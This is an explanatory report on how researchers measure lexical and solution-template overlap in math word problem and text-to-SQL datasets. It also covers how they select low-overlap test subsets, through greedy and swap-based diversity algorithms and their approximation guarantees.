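# Low-overlap test splits: checking whether language models rely on repeated wording and repeated solution templates

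## Random splits, repeated wording and repeated equations

Researchers use low-overlap test splits to check whether a language system has learned a task or only the patterns of one dataset. A benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with known answers, often contains items that closely resemble one another, such as the same story with new names or a new story that leads to the same equation. A system trained on one of these items can often answer the others without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. To find out how much of a score comes from such repetition, researchers select items that share few words or few solution patterns, test the system on them, and compare the result with its score on randomly chosen data.

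The simplest cases come from research on math word problems between 2014 and 2017. The programs learned from a few hundred to about 1,500 problems, few enough for a person to read them all and see what repeats.

### Training data and test data

A machine-learning system learns from training data, which consists of items paired with correct answers. Its developers then score it on test data, the items they held out of training. The score should indicate how the system would do on new problems, but it does so only if the test items differ from the training data in the same way those problems do.

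Most developers use a random split, which assigns each item to the training or test set by chance. This prevents anyone from picking flattering test items and gives both sets about the same mix of easy and hard problems. But the two sets will also be alike in other ways. If a fifth of a dataset consists of variations on one story, those variations will make up about a fifth of the training data and about a fifth of the test data.

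With only a few hundred items, a single test set is so small that chance affects the score. Cross-validation reduces this effect. Developers divide the data into equal parts, or folds, test on each fold in turn after training on the rest, and average the results. In five-fold cross-validation on 508 problems, each fold holds about 102 problems, the system trains on the other 406 or so, and after five rounds every problem has been used once for testing. In *Unit Dependency Graph and its Application to Arithmetic Word Problem Solving*, Roy and Roth (2017) also set aside a fifth of the training data in each round to tune the system's settings, then retrain on all of it, a common practice in such work. Cross-validation does not reduce repetition, because every fold is a random sample of the same repetitive dataset.

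### The seashell problems

A math word problem describes a situation involving numbers and asks a question about it. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a mathematics education review, reprints a typical one: Katie picks 3 tulips and 9 roses for bouquets but uses only 10 of the flowers, so how many extra flowers did she pick? The answer is (3+9)-10, or 2. A solver is a system that takes a problem in ordinary language and returns an answer, an equation or, in other tasks, a database query. Such programs date back to 1964, according to *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?*, a survey by Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues (2022), and for decades they used hand-written rules. Solvers that learn from examples took over from 2014.

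Computers can easily do the arithmetic in a word problem, but turning the story into the right equation is harder because a small change of wording can change the equation. If John has 3 more cats than Tina, one adds; if he has 3 times as many, one multiplies, even though the verbs in the two stories are identical. Koncel-Kedziorski, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2015) give this example in *Parsing Algebraic Word Problems into Equations*. They assembled 508 problems from school-exercise websites and an earlier dataset, and noticed that many asked for the total number of seashells two people had collected on a beach, with only the names and numbers changed.

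Suppose the training data contain a problem in which Tom finds 15 seashells and Fred finds 43, with the equation 15+43, and the test data contain one in which Mary finds 20 and Joan finds 12. A solver can get the second problem right by finding the training problem with the most words in common, copying its equation and putting in the new numbers. *Data-Driven Methods for Solving Algebra Word Problems* (2018) describes an earlier solver for Chinese algebra problems that combines this kind of retrieval with a neural network. A solver can also store the training equations with their numbers removed and learn which words tend to go with which equation, so that "seashells" and "together" point to a+b. Neither method requires the solver to represent two heaps of shells being combined into one.

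A template is an equation with its specific values replaced by placeholders. The problem about Katie's flowers has the template (a+b)-c. The opening example in *MAWPS* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Roy and colleagues, 2016), a repository of math word problems, has the same template. In it, Rachel has two coloring books with 23 and 32 pictures, has colored 44, and wants to know how many remain. The two problems share almost no content words, but a template stored from one can be used to solve the other. Repeated wording and repeated templates often occur together, as in the beach example, but they are separate kinds of reuse.

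Word problems about seashells can require different operations. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022) includes one in which Tom finds 5 shells and gives Jessica 2 of them, so the solver has to subtract. *Tab-CoT* (2023) includes another in which Tom finds 15 and Fred finds 43, they discover that 29 are cracked, and the question is how many they found together. The answer is 58, because the cracked shells still count. A solver that had learned to add whenever a problem mentions seashells would get the first problem wrong and the second right, ignoring what happened in the story both times.

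The link between seashells and addition is a spurious association, meaning that it connects a surface feature with an answer in the dataset but does not hold in the task itself. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues wanted to reduce repeated wording in the MAWPS collection for this reason. Several problems there might describe ticket sales for a play, with only the numbers of adults and children changed. Even a single common word can create a spurious association. Roy and Roth (2017), in *Mapping to Declarative Knowledge for Word Problem Solving*, found that the verb "give" went only with subtraction in their dataset. Yet the same paper contains a problem in which Tim gives away 3 of 6 kittens and then Sara gives him 9, so one "gave" calls for subtraction and the other for addition. A random split cannot expose the false rule, because "give" also goes only with subtraction in the test folds, and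 a solver that subtracts at every "give" will still be right.

In *The Gap of Semantic Parsing*, a survey of solvers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) observed that many systems had promising results on small datasets built by their own developers, but none reached high precision on large, diverse ones. Repetition in the small datasets could have inflated those results, but the larger datasets may also contain harder problems, and the comparison alone cannot separate the two explanations. Sundaram and colleagues found that BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, brought smaller gains on word problems than on other language tasks. They suspected that the word-problem datasets were either too small or so repetitive in wording that they contained few distinct problems.

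### Five solvers

Five solvers recur in the experiments on overlap. They differ in how much they must take from training ready-made.

*Learning to Automatically Solve Algebra Word Problems* (Kushman, Artzi and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that collects templates from the training equations, chooses one for each new problem, and fills its slots with numbers and nouns from the text. The system scores every combination of template and filling with a weighted sum of features, including the problem's single words and word pairs. For example, the word "chemist" may raise the score of the template for mixing two solutions.

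ALGES, a system by Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, builds equations from their parts. It generates up to 100 candidate equation trees, with numbers and the unknown as leaves and operations as branching points. It favors candidates whose units are compatible. One learned model scores each operation in a candidate, another scores the whole equation, and ALGES selects the candidate with the best combined score.

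LCA++ extends the solver that Roy and Roth (2015) presented in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*. For each pair of numbers in the text, it predicts the operation at their lowest common ancestor, the point where their branches meet in the solution tree. In (3+5)×9, for example, 3 and 5 meet at an addition, while 3 and 9 meet at a multiplication. The solver then searches for the expression that best matches these predictions, leaving out numbers it classifies as irrelevant.

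UNITDEP, from Roy and Roth's paper on unit dependency graphs, adds a map of units to LCA++. The map records which quantities have the same unit and which are rates, such as 8 flowers per bouquet, and the solver discards expressions that conflict with the map. Given 26 boys and 46 girls to split into groups of 9, LCA++ multiplied the total by 9, while UNITDEP divided it by 9.

KNOWLEDGE, the solver in Roy and Roth's paper on declarative knowledge, chooses a concept for each operation (a transfer between people, compatible units, parts of a whole, or an explicit comparison). It then chooses one of 31 hand-written rules for these concepts, and that rule determines the operation. The transfer rules depend on who gives and who receives, so the solver can subtract Tim's 3 kittens and add Sara's 9.

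The template matcher is the only one of the five solvers that cannot produce an equation form absent from training. The other four assemble their equations piece by piece; Roy and Roth point out that their solver could handle a problem requiring both addition and multiplication without having seen the two combined. But these four cover a narrower range of equations. ALGES is limited to single equations with one unknown, and LCA++, UNITDEP and KNOWLEDGE to arithmetic expressions, whereas the template matcher can solve two equations in two unknowns. A solver that can produce new equation forms may also still rely on familiar wording. LCA++ uses the words around a number as evidence for the operation, so it could build an expression of a form it had never seen and still subtract whenever "give" appears near a number.

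The template matcher was unlikely to be tested on a new template because of how its dataset was filtered. Kushman and colleagues began with 1,024 questions from a tutoring website and dropped every problem whose template occurred fewer than six times, so that each template would appear at least a few times in training. This left 514 problems and 28 distinct systems of equations, about 18 problems to each. Every test problem therefore shared its template with at least five others. If the folds are random, the chance that all five land in the test problem's own fold, leaving none for training, is about one fifth to the fifth power, or 0.03%. The filtering was sensible for a first learning system with little data, but it meant that cross-validation could barely test how the solver would handle an unfamiliar equation.

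### Three meanings of overlap

The word "overlap" has three uses that are easy to confuse.

Overlap among all items is a property of the whole dataset, before any split. It is high if, for example, many problems are about seashells or many have the solution a+b. One way to measure it is to average a similarity score over every pair of problems.

Overlap between training and test items is a property of a particular split, and it lets a solver benefit from reuse. The same dataset can have a lot of overlap or none, depending on how it is split. If every seashell problem goes into the training data, the dataset is as repetitive as before, but no test problem mentions a shell.

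Overlap inside one item occurs in tasks such as natural language inference, where each item has two sentences and the system must decide whether one follows from the other. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so a system that treats shared words as evidence that one sentence follows from the other will wrongly accept the inference. This weakness is well known, but it concerns how the parts of an item relate to each other, which is outside the scope of this report.

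Researchers often measure overlap among all items in a collection and use it to draw conclusions about overlap between training and test data. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues did this when they concluded that the template matcher depends on what its training and test sets have in common. This indirect measure is reasonable with random folds, because a collection with fewer repeats will usually have fewer repeats on opposite sides of the split.

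### The reasoning behind the test

If a solver relies on repeated wording or equations, removing the repetition should lower its score more than removing the same amount of data at random. The random comparison is needed because a low-overlap subset is nearly always smaller than the dataset it comes from. For example, cutting a dataset from 508 problems to 254 reduces the training set in five-fold cross-validation from about 406 problems to about 203, which would lower most solvers' scores whichever problems were removed. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues therefore also ran their MAWPS experiments on a random subset of the same size. The evidence about repetition is the difference in scores between the two subsets, not the drop from the full dataset.

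One can also compare solvers with each other. The template matcher should lose more accuracy than ALGES when templates stop repeating, because ALGES can build an equation it has not seen. Both solvers use the same subset, so its size is the same for both, but one may need more examples than the other. Checking this still requires a random subset of the same size.

The prediction applies only to the kind of reuse that the subset removes. A solver that does as well on problems with few shared words as on a random subset of equal size may still subtract whenever a problem contains "give", since two problems can share that verb and almost no other words.

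## How overlap in wording and in solution templates is measured

Researchers need to measure overlap before they can select items with little of it. They have used several measures, and a dataset that looks repetitive by one can look varied by another. Some measures describe a whole collection, some are based on each item's closest match, and some compare test items with training items. They also differ in how much detail researchers remove from a problem or an equation before comparing it with others.

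### Ratios for a whole dataset

In their 2015 paper on ALGES, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues used two simple ratios:

Lexical overlap = total content words / distinct content words

Template overlap = number of problems / number of distinct templates

Lexical overlap is the average number of times each distinct content word occurs in a dataset. A dataset with 1,000 content words, 250 of them distinct, has a lexical overlap of 4. Content words are common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, counted in their dictionary form, so "shell" and "shells" count as one word. SingleEq, a collection of 508 problems, had a lexical overlap of 4.3 and a template overlap of 10.4.

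Both ratios depend on the size of the dataset. A random half of a dataset contains about half of its words but usually more than half of its distinct words, so its word ratio is lower. The template ratio falls in the same way. Six problems with the templates A, A, A, B, B and C have three distinct templates, so their ratio is 2. If we draw three of the six at random, the ratio averages about 1.4. In the 2015 paper, template overlap dropped from 10.4 to 2.1 in the smallest subset, which had 63 problems. Some of that drop would have occurred even if the 63 problems had been picked at random.

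The template ratio also doesn't measure how evenly the problems are spread across templates. Six problems with the templates A, A, B, B, C and C have a ratio of 2 as well, although no template is as common as A was in the first set.

### Averages over all pairs

For the MAWPS repository a year later, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues switched to averages over pairs of problems. They take the set W(p) of distinct single words (unigrams) and pairs of adjacent words (bigrams) in a problem p. The lexical overlap of two problems is the number of unigrams and bigrams they share, divided by the number that occur in either one, a ratio known as Jaccard similarity:

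PairLex(p, q) = |W(p) ∩ W(q)| / |W(p) ∪ W(q)|

The lexical overlap of a dataset D is the average over all its pairs. With n problems there are N = n(n−1)/2 pairs, so

Lex(D) = (1/N) × the sum of PairLex(p, q) over all pairs

For example, "Sam found N shells" and "Ann found N shells", where N stands for any number, each have four unigrams and three bigrams. They share "found", "N", "shells", "found N" and "N shells". The other four ("Sam", "Ann", "Sam found" and "Ann found") each occur in only one sentence. The overlap is therefore 5 out of 9, or 56%.

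The result depends on whether the numbers are replaced. If they are left as 15 in one sentence and 20 in the other, only "found" and "shells" match out of 12 unigrams and bigrams, and the overlap drops to 17%. Replacing the names as well as the numbers would raise it to 100%.

Template overlap works the same way, except that each pair scores either 1 or 0:

PairTempl(p, q) = 1 if p and q have the same template, otherwise 0

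Tmpl(D) = (1/N) × the sum of PairTempl(p, q) over all pairs

The six problems with templates A, A, A, B, B and C form 15 pairs. Three pairs share template A and one shares template B, so 4 of the 15 pairs match, or 27%. This is also the chance that two problems drawn at random have the same template. Unlike the 2015 ratios, the pairwise average does not tend to fall in a smaller random subset, because every pair is equally likely to be included.

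Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues reported these values for the six datasets in the repository:

| Dataset | Content | Problems | Lexical overlap | Template overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub | addition and subtraction | 395 | 7.9% | 37.2% |
| SingleOp | one operation | 562 | 7.8% | 25.4% |
| MultiArith | several steps | 600 | 9.4% | 22.1% |
| SingleEq | one equation | 508 | 6.8% | 17.9% |
| SimulEq-S | one or two equations | 514 | 6.0% | 12.5% |
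| SimulEq-L | one or more equations | 1,155 | 5.7% | 3.3% |

Lexical overlap hardly varies, while template overlap falls steeply as the equations become more complex. Much of that fall occurs because problems that need only addition and subtraction have few possible templates, so they will often share them however carefully someone collects the problems.

The ratio of problems to templates leaves out how unevenly problems are spread across templates. SingleEq has 508 problems and averages 10.4 per template, so it has about 49 templates. If each template covered the same number of problems, two random problems would match about 2% of the time, but the pairwise figure is 17.9%. The two papers define templates slightly differently, but a few very common templates probably account for most of the gap.

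MAWPS uses the mean of lexical and template overlap, H(D) = ½(Lex(D) + Tmpl(D)), to reduce both at once. Template overlap varies far more between datasets than lexical overlap does, so differences in H(D) come mostly from templates.

Averages over pairs are still common. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) gives the same formula with distances instead of similarities. These are usually distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

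### Duplicates and the closest match

A dataset can have a low average overlap and still be full of duplicates. Suppose 500 problems consist of 250 pairs of exact duplicates, and any two other problems overlap by 6%. Only 250 of the 124,750 possible pairs are duplicates, so the average overlap is 6.2%, compared with 6% if there were no duplicates. Yet in random five-fold cross-validation, about 80% of the test problems would have an exact copy in the training data.

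The MAWPS datasets AddSub, SingleOp and SingleEq each have an average lexical overlap below 8%. But Miao, Liang and Su (2021), in *A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers*, found that 22% of the problems in AddSub, 28% in SingleOp and 20% in SingleEq were identical to another problem in the same dataset. They had first removed very common words and replaced names and numbers with symbols, so problems that differed only in these counted as identical.

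Miao and colleagues measured each problem's similarity to its nearest neighbor, the problem most like it. They used BLEU, a score from machine translation that reflects how many runs of one to four words in one text also occur in another. BLEU can change when the two texts trade places, so they averaged both directions. The lexicon diversity of problem i is

LD(i) = 1 − the maximum, over all other problems j, of ½[BLEU(i, j) + BLEU(j, i)]

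Corpus Lexicon Diversity (CLD) is the mean of LD over all problems. A lower CLD indicates more overlap, and a CLD of 0 means that every problem has an identical counterpart. In the dataset of 500 problems above, the CLD would be 0 even though the average overlap was 6.2%.

ASDiv, the dataset that Miao and colleagues introduced, has 2,305 problems and a CLD of 0.49. MathQA, a collection of about 37,000 exam-style problems, has a CLD of 0.05, and 85% of its problems have an identical counterpart. In one group of 105 problems, the solver has to find a train's length from its speed and the number of seconds it takes to pass a pole.

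The comparison favors ASDiv in several ways. A problem in a larger collection has more potential neighbors, so its closest match tends to be closer. For ASDiv, Miao and colleagues compared only problems of the same type, such as subtraction or ratio, which can only raise the diversity score. They also used the measure while building ASDiv, dropping or rewriting problems that were too similar to existing ones. These differences don't account for the 105 versions of one train problem, but the gap between 0.49 and 0.05 probably overstates the difference in variety.

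Miao and colleagues applied the same formula to grammar by replacing each word with its part of speech. "Mary has 5 books" became "proper noun, verb, number, plural noun". The share of problems with an identical counterpart rose to 46% in AddSub, 54% in SingleOp and 33% in SingleEq, compared with 4% in ASDiv.

Another option is to limit the overlap between any two problems. Roy and Roth did this for AllArith, a dataset they pooled from earlier collections for their work on unit dependency graphs. They removed problems until no two matched on more than 80% of their unigrams and bigrams, which left 831 problems. They chose the 80% limit by hand, judging that problems with about that much overlap were different enough.

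This rule removes exact duplicates, but its effect on near-duplicates depends on their length and on how many words differ. The average problem in SingleEq has about 30 words. Suppose two problems each have 30 words, with no word repeated within a problem, and differ only in one name and one number. Their PairLex overlap is about 82%, so the rule removes one of them. If a second number also differs, the overlap is about 74% and the rule can keep both, although a person would call them the same problem.

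In their 2015 paper on arithmetic problems, Roy and Roth replaced numbers and nouns with part-of-speech tags before comparing the problems. This makes "Sam found 15 shells" and "Ann found 20 coins" identical but keeps the verb, which often indicates the operation. They grouped problems that were more than 90% similar into clusters, kept at most five from each cluster, and put each cluster entirely in one fold.

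MAWPS calls the resulting dataset SingleOp. It keeps up to five near-copies per cluster, which may explain why Miao and colleagues still found so many identical problems in it. The original folds should keep those copies on the same side of the split, but dividing the same 562 problems into new random folds can separate them.

More recent papers have tested whether diversity measures respond to duplicates. *PLDiv* (2026) describes a check that replaces 10%, 25%, 50% and then 75% of a dataset with near-duplicates of the remaining items, keeps the dataset's size and mix of categories fixed, and tests whether the measure falls each time. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared measures on simulated datasets, including one with two tight clusters, and concluded that a sum of distances should give more weight to close neighbors.

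### Comparing test items with training items

A nearest-neighbor score for a whole collection shows whether near-copies exist, but not whether they are in the training data when a solver meets a test item. For that, one has to search the training set alone. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a paper on filtering harmful prompts, uses the highest Jaccard similarity between a test item and any training item:

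Similarity(test item i) = the maximum, over all training items j, of Jaccard(i, j)

The paper applies this measure twice, once to single words, leaving out very common ones, and once to word pairs. It treats scores below 0.3 as low and scores from 0.3 up to 0.7 as moderate.

Miao and colleagues also measure diversity within the test set, because low overlap with the training data is not enough to make a good test. They give the example of a test set made of 300 copies of one problem unlike anything in the training data. Every item would score as new, but the test would measure performance on only one problem.

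MathQA's CLD varies widely depending on which problems are compared. It is 0.05 across the whole collection, 0.27 within the official test set, and 0.85 between the official test and training sets, the highest of any dataset examined. Most near-copies must therefore be on the same side of the official split as the problems they resemble.

In cross-validation on 3,000 arithmetic problems from MathQA, only 7% had a diversity of 0.5 or more relative to the training data, compared with 48% for the arithmetic part of ASDiv. This result is very different from the one for the official MathQA split, but the comparison is rough because the 3,000 problems are not a random sample of MathQA.

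Jaccard similarity works poorly when the two texts differ greatly in length. If a web page of 1,000 words contains a 20-word test question in full, the two share only a small fraction of their combined wording. Containment solves this by dividing by the length of the test item alone:

Containment = word runs shared with the training text / word runs in the test item

The copied question now scores 100%. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) uses this measure, with runs of 14 and 18 words, to look for copied test questions in a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Runs this long rarely match by accident, but they miss light rewording. A question with a different name or number every ten words shares no 14-word run with its original. Questions shorter than 14 words cannot be scored.

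For two whole datasets, *ThoughtSource* (2023) divides the number of shared three-word runs by the number in the smaller dataset:

Overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

The questions in MAWPS and ASDiv overlap significantly, possibly because both datasets drew on the same websites. Training on one and testing on the other is therefore a weaker test of how well a model handles new wording than it appears.

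### What counts as the same template

Template overlap depends on how much of the original solution a template keeps. MAWPS replaces the numbers in an equation with letters in the order they appear. Both (12×2)+7 and (6×15)+105 become (a×b)+c, but 7+(12×2) becomes a+(b×c), which counts as a different template. If one of the three A problems in the earlier example had its equation written this way, only 2 of the 15 pairs would match, and template overlap would drop from 27% to 13% even though the problems were the same.

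Placeholders can also record the order of the numbers in the problem text. If a problem mentions 5 and then 3, the sum 5+3 becomes n1+n2 and 3+5 becomes n2+n1, whereas MAWPS would turn both into a+b. *Translating a Math Word Problem to an Expression Tree* (2018) merges such variants by replacing the longer of two equivalent templates with the shorter one and by keeping the numbers as close as possible to their order in the text. It then converts the equation to a tree, which removes differences due only to brackets.

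Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, count solution templates after replacing every number with the same symbol, so their count ignores the order of the numbers. In one of their problems, John has 8 marbles and 3 stones, and the solver must find how many more marbles than stones he has. The solution is n1−n2, where n1 and n2 are the first and second numbers in the text. If the text mentions the stones first, the solution is n2−n1, but the two count as one template. A solver that always subtracts the second number from the first would get the reversed problem wrong, even though its template counts as familiar. By this count, their dataset SVAMP has 26 templates in 1,000 problems, and the arithmetic part of ASDiv has 19 in 1,218.

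Longer expressions can be written in even more ways. Roy and Roth's 2015 solver uses monotonic trees, which put everything to be added on one side of a single subtraction and everything to be taken away on the other. The expression (3×5)+7−8−9 becomes ((3×5)+7)−(8+9). Multiplication and division follow the same pattern. Roy and Roth proved that every expression that uses each number at most once has such a tree, and that all such trees for one expression have the same operation joining any two numbers. They used this form to give the solver a single correct operation to learn for each pair, but it can also be used to check whether two differently written solutions match.

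Algebra software can go further and simplify the equation, although this may remove steps of the solution. In an example from *Reverse Operation based Data Augmentation for Solving Math Word Problems* (2020), the program SymPy reduces c−a−c+(c×a)+(b/b) to −a+1+(a×c), which has the same value but no longer contains b. Equivalent equations can also involve different steps. If 3 shelves and 5 other shelves hold 9 books each, the total can be calculated as (3+5)×9 or (3×9)+(5×9). A solver that copies stored templates needs only one of these, but a solver that builds equations step by step takes different steps for each.

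Systems of equations are harder still to compare by eye. Upadhyay and Chang (2016), in *Annotating Derivations*, count two templates as equivalent if they can produce the same equation systems once their placeholders are matched up. With m and n as the unknowns, one of their examples is the pair

m = A + Bn, m = C − n

m + n = A, m − Cn = B

Renaming A, B and C in the first template as B, C and A and rearranging gives the second. To find such cases, a program tries every way of matching the placeholders of two templates, fills them with random values and solves both systems. If the solutions agree in ten rounds, it treats the templates as equivalent. Merging equivalent templates reduced the template count by at least 20% in each of three datasets, and a manual check found no wrong merges. Without this step, a dataset looks more varied than it is, and a template that seems new in the test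 set may be in the training data in another form.

Replacing numbers with placeholders can be ambiguous. In one of Upadhyay and Chang's problems, three numbers in the text have the value 5, and the equations are 5m = 15n and 5m + 5n = 100. Giving every 5 the same letter produces Am = Bn and Am + An = C. But each 5 comes from a different place in the story, so the correct template is Am = Bn and Cm + Dn = E. At least a fifth of the problems in each dataset had numbers that could be matched to the text in more than one way, and Upadhyay and Chang had people settle these cases.

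The choice has even larger effects in text-to-SQL, where a system turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Consider two queries about US geography:

`SELECT city_name FROM city WHERE state_name = "alabama"`

`SELECT river_name FROM river WHERE traverse = "florida"`

If a template hides only the values "alabama" and "florida", the two queries have different templates. If it also hides table and column names, they share a template that selects a column from a table where another column has a given value.

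In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) counted distinct queries with values hidden, and distinct patterns with table and column names hidden too. GeoQuery, a set of 877 geography questions, has 246 distinct queries and 98 patterns. WikiSQL, which consists largely of automatically generated queries, has 80,654 questions, 77,840 distinct queries and only 488 patterns. Almost none of WikiSQL's queries repeat, but a single pattern covers 42,816 questions, so two questions drawn at random would both have that pattern about 28% of the time.

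Finegan-Dollak and colleagues hid only the values in queries when they divided data into training and test sets. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, also hid table and column names, because otherwise a test query could differ from a training query only in those names. Hiding the names as well is better for testing whether a system can produce new query structures. If only the values are hidden, a familiar structure with new columns also counts as new, which is reasonable if choosing the right columns is part of the skill being tested.

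SQL also needs a standard form, because some parts of a query can be reordered without changing its result. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues alphabetized columns, tables and conditions, and standardized abbreviations, capitalization and spacing. Checking by hand, they still found groups of equivalent questions with different SQL, involving 380 queries in the flight dataset ATIS, 152 in Scholar, which covers academic papers, and 39 in GeoQuery. An automatic comparison would have counted these as different templates, and a split based on it could have put one version in the training data and another in the test set.

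## How a low-overlap subset is selected

For the MAWPS repository, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues wrote a program that selects a low-overlap subset of a dataset. It builds the subset one problem at a time, always adding the problem that overlaps least with those already chosen. On the six MAWPS datasets, it reduced lexical overlap by about a fifth, while the reduction in template overlap ranged from almost none to nearly complete.

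### Adding one problem at a time

The user sets the size of the subset, k. The program picks a random problem as the start of the subset D′. For every problem p not yet chosen, it then adds up the lexical overlaps with the chosen ones:

f(p, D′) = the sum of PairLex(p, q) over all problems q in D′

The procedure adds the problem with the smallest total and repeats this step until D′ contains k problems. It is greedy, meaning that it takes the best option at each step and never removes a problem it has added.

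Template overlap works the same way, except that the total is the number of chosen problems with the same template as p. So the program adds a problem with an unused template whenever one is left. Once every template is in the subset, it adds a problem whose template is the least frequent there so far.

When k is 3, the program might start with an A from the six problems with templates A, A, A, B, B and C. The other two A problems then each have a total of 1, and the B and C problems each have a total of 0, so the program adds one of those, say a B. Only the C problem still has a total of 0, so the program adds it next. The subset A, B, C has a template overlap of 0, compared with 27% for all six problems.

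If k is 4, the program must add one more problem, but no new template is left. The remaining two A problems and one B problem each match one chosen problem, so they are tied. Whichever one the program adds, one of the six pairs in the subset will match, which gives a template overlap of 17%.

Wording can break such ties when MAWPS minimizes H(D), the mean of the lexical and template overlaps. Suppose the two remaining A problems have total lexical overlaps of 0.40 and 0.50 with the three chosen problems, and the B problem has a total of 0.20. Each candidate also has one template match. The combined totals are ½(0.40 + 1) = 0.70 and ½(0.50 + 1) = 0.75 for the A problems and ½(0.20 + 1) = 0.60 for the B problem, so the program adds the B problem.

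One template match adds as much to the total as a typical lexical overlap of 7% with each of 14 problems. So in the first steps, nearly every choice will depend on template matches, and wording will do little more than break ties.

### Why the program does not look for the best subset

A greedy procedure can miss the subset with the least overlap. Suppose problems X and Y overlap by 10%, X and Z by 12%, and Y and Z not at all. The best pair is Y and Z, but a greedy procedure that starts with X will keep it and add Y.

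Checking every subset would avoid this mistake, but there are far too many. SingleEq has 508 problems, and the number of ways to choose 254 of them has 152 digits. Nobody has found a cleverer algorithm that is fast in every case. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues point out that the task is an instance of the remote clique problem, which is to choose the k points in a set that have the largest total distance between them. Here the points are word problems, and the distance between two problems is one minus their overlap.

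*The Remote-Clique Problem Revisited* (Birnbaum, 2006) notes that the remote clique problem is NP-hard because an algorithm for it would also solve the clique problem. The clique problem is to decide whether a network contains k points that are all directly linked to one another. It becomes a remote clique problem if the distance is set to 2 between linked points and 1 between all other points. If the network contains a clique of size k, the k points with the largest total distance between them form one. No known algorithm solves every case of the clique problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

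When only template overlap counts, the greedy procedure always reaches the lowest possible overlap, whichever problem it starts with. If a subset already has x problems with a given template, adding another creates x new matching pairs, so each further problem with that template adds more overlap than the last. The program therefore never has to undo a choice if it always adds a problem whose template is the rarest in the subset among those still available. When wording also counts, the procedure only approximates the lowest overlap.

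### What the factor-2 guarantee covers

Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues cite a proof that the greedy procedure has an approximation ratio of 2, meaning that the total distance in its subset is at least half the largest possible. The proof requires the triangle inequality, which states that going from p to r through q is never shorter than going directly. Distances based on Jaccard similarity satisfy it, and *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (Kosub, 2016) gives two short proofs. The template distance, which is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise, also satisfies it, as does the average of the two distances.

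Borodin, Jain and colleagues (2012) report in *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates* that the first analysis of a greedy procedure that adds one point at a time guaranteed at least a quarter of the best possible total. Later work raised the guarantee to a half.

For word problems, even the better bound barely limits overlap. SingleEq has an average lexical overlap of 6.8%, so its average distance is 93.2%. Even if some subset of 254 problems had no overlap at all, the bound would guarantee an average distance of only 50%. A subset with an average overlap of 50%, more than seven times that of the full dataset, would meet this guarantee. A random selection of 254 problems would normally meet it too.

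In Birnbaum's worst case, the procedure selects a subset with more overlap than the full set. Translated into overlaps, an example could have eight problems, four of which share nothing with one another, while every other pair overlaps by 50%. The average overlap of all eight is 39%. Suppose the program must choose four and starts outside the group with no overlap. All candidates are tied as long as it keeps picking from outside that group, so unlucky tie-breaking can lead it to select the other four problems. Their average overlap is 50%, compared with 0 for the group it missed. Real texts cannot produce these exact numbers, since one problem cannot overlap by 50% with each of four others that have nothing in common. But the guarantee relies only on the triangle inequality, which this example satisfies.

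In practice the greedy procedure does better than its worst case. Birnbaum ran it on artificial networks of 1,000 points to select subsets of 2 to 256, and the result was always at least three quarters of the best value. Trying every point as the start and keeping the best result improved it further, and would take only 508 runs on SingleEq. But these networks contained a planted group of distant points and had little in common with word problems. A subset with three quarters of the largest distance could also still have an average overlap of 25% or more.

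A guarantee on overlap itself, such as "at most twice the minimum", would be more useful. But an algorithm with that guarantee would have to find a subset with no overlap whenever one exists, because twice zero is zero. For arbitrary distances, finding such a subset again means solving the clique problem.

### Improving a subset by swapping

A procedure that can replace items it has already chosen has a better guarantee. Hanaka, Kiyomi and colleagues (2022), in *Frameworks to Design Approximation Algorithms for Finding Diverse Solutions in Combinatorial Problems*, describe one that starts with any k items. In each round, it swaps a chosen item for an unchosen one, picking the swap that raises the total distance most. It stops when no swap helps or after a set number of rounds. For distances of negative type, the resulting total is at least 1 − 2/k times the largest possible total.

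Jaccard distance is of negative type. If we put all the words and word pairs in a random order, each problem has one entry that comes first among those it contains. The chance that two problems have different first entries is exactly their Jaccard distance. Jaccard distance is therefore an average, over all orders, of distances that are 0 if the first entries match and 1 if they differ. Each of those distances is of negative type, so their average is too.

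With k = 254, the guarantee rises from 50% to 99.2% of the largest possible average distance, and the search needs fewer than 4,000 swaps. The greedy program found a subset of SingleEq with an overlap of 5.4%, so the largest possible average distance is at least 94.6%. Swapping would therefore guarantee an overlap of at most about 6.1%, below the full dataset's 6.8%. MAWPS uses only the greedy steps, but one could run the swaps on its output to see whether they reduce the overlap below 5.4%.

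Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *SPEED-Bench*, a benchmark for speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller model draft text for it to check. To choose 80 varied prompts in each of 11 categories, they started from a random prompt, repeatedly added the one least similar to those already chosen, and then swapped prompts until no swap lowered the total similarity. They compared embeddings instead of words. In every category, the selected prompts were less similar to one another on average than prompts picked at random from the same pool. Average similarity across the whole benchmark was 40% lower than in an earlier one, SpecBench, but part of that gain came from better sources, since even random prompts from the new pool were more varied than SpecBench in most categories.

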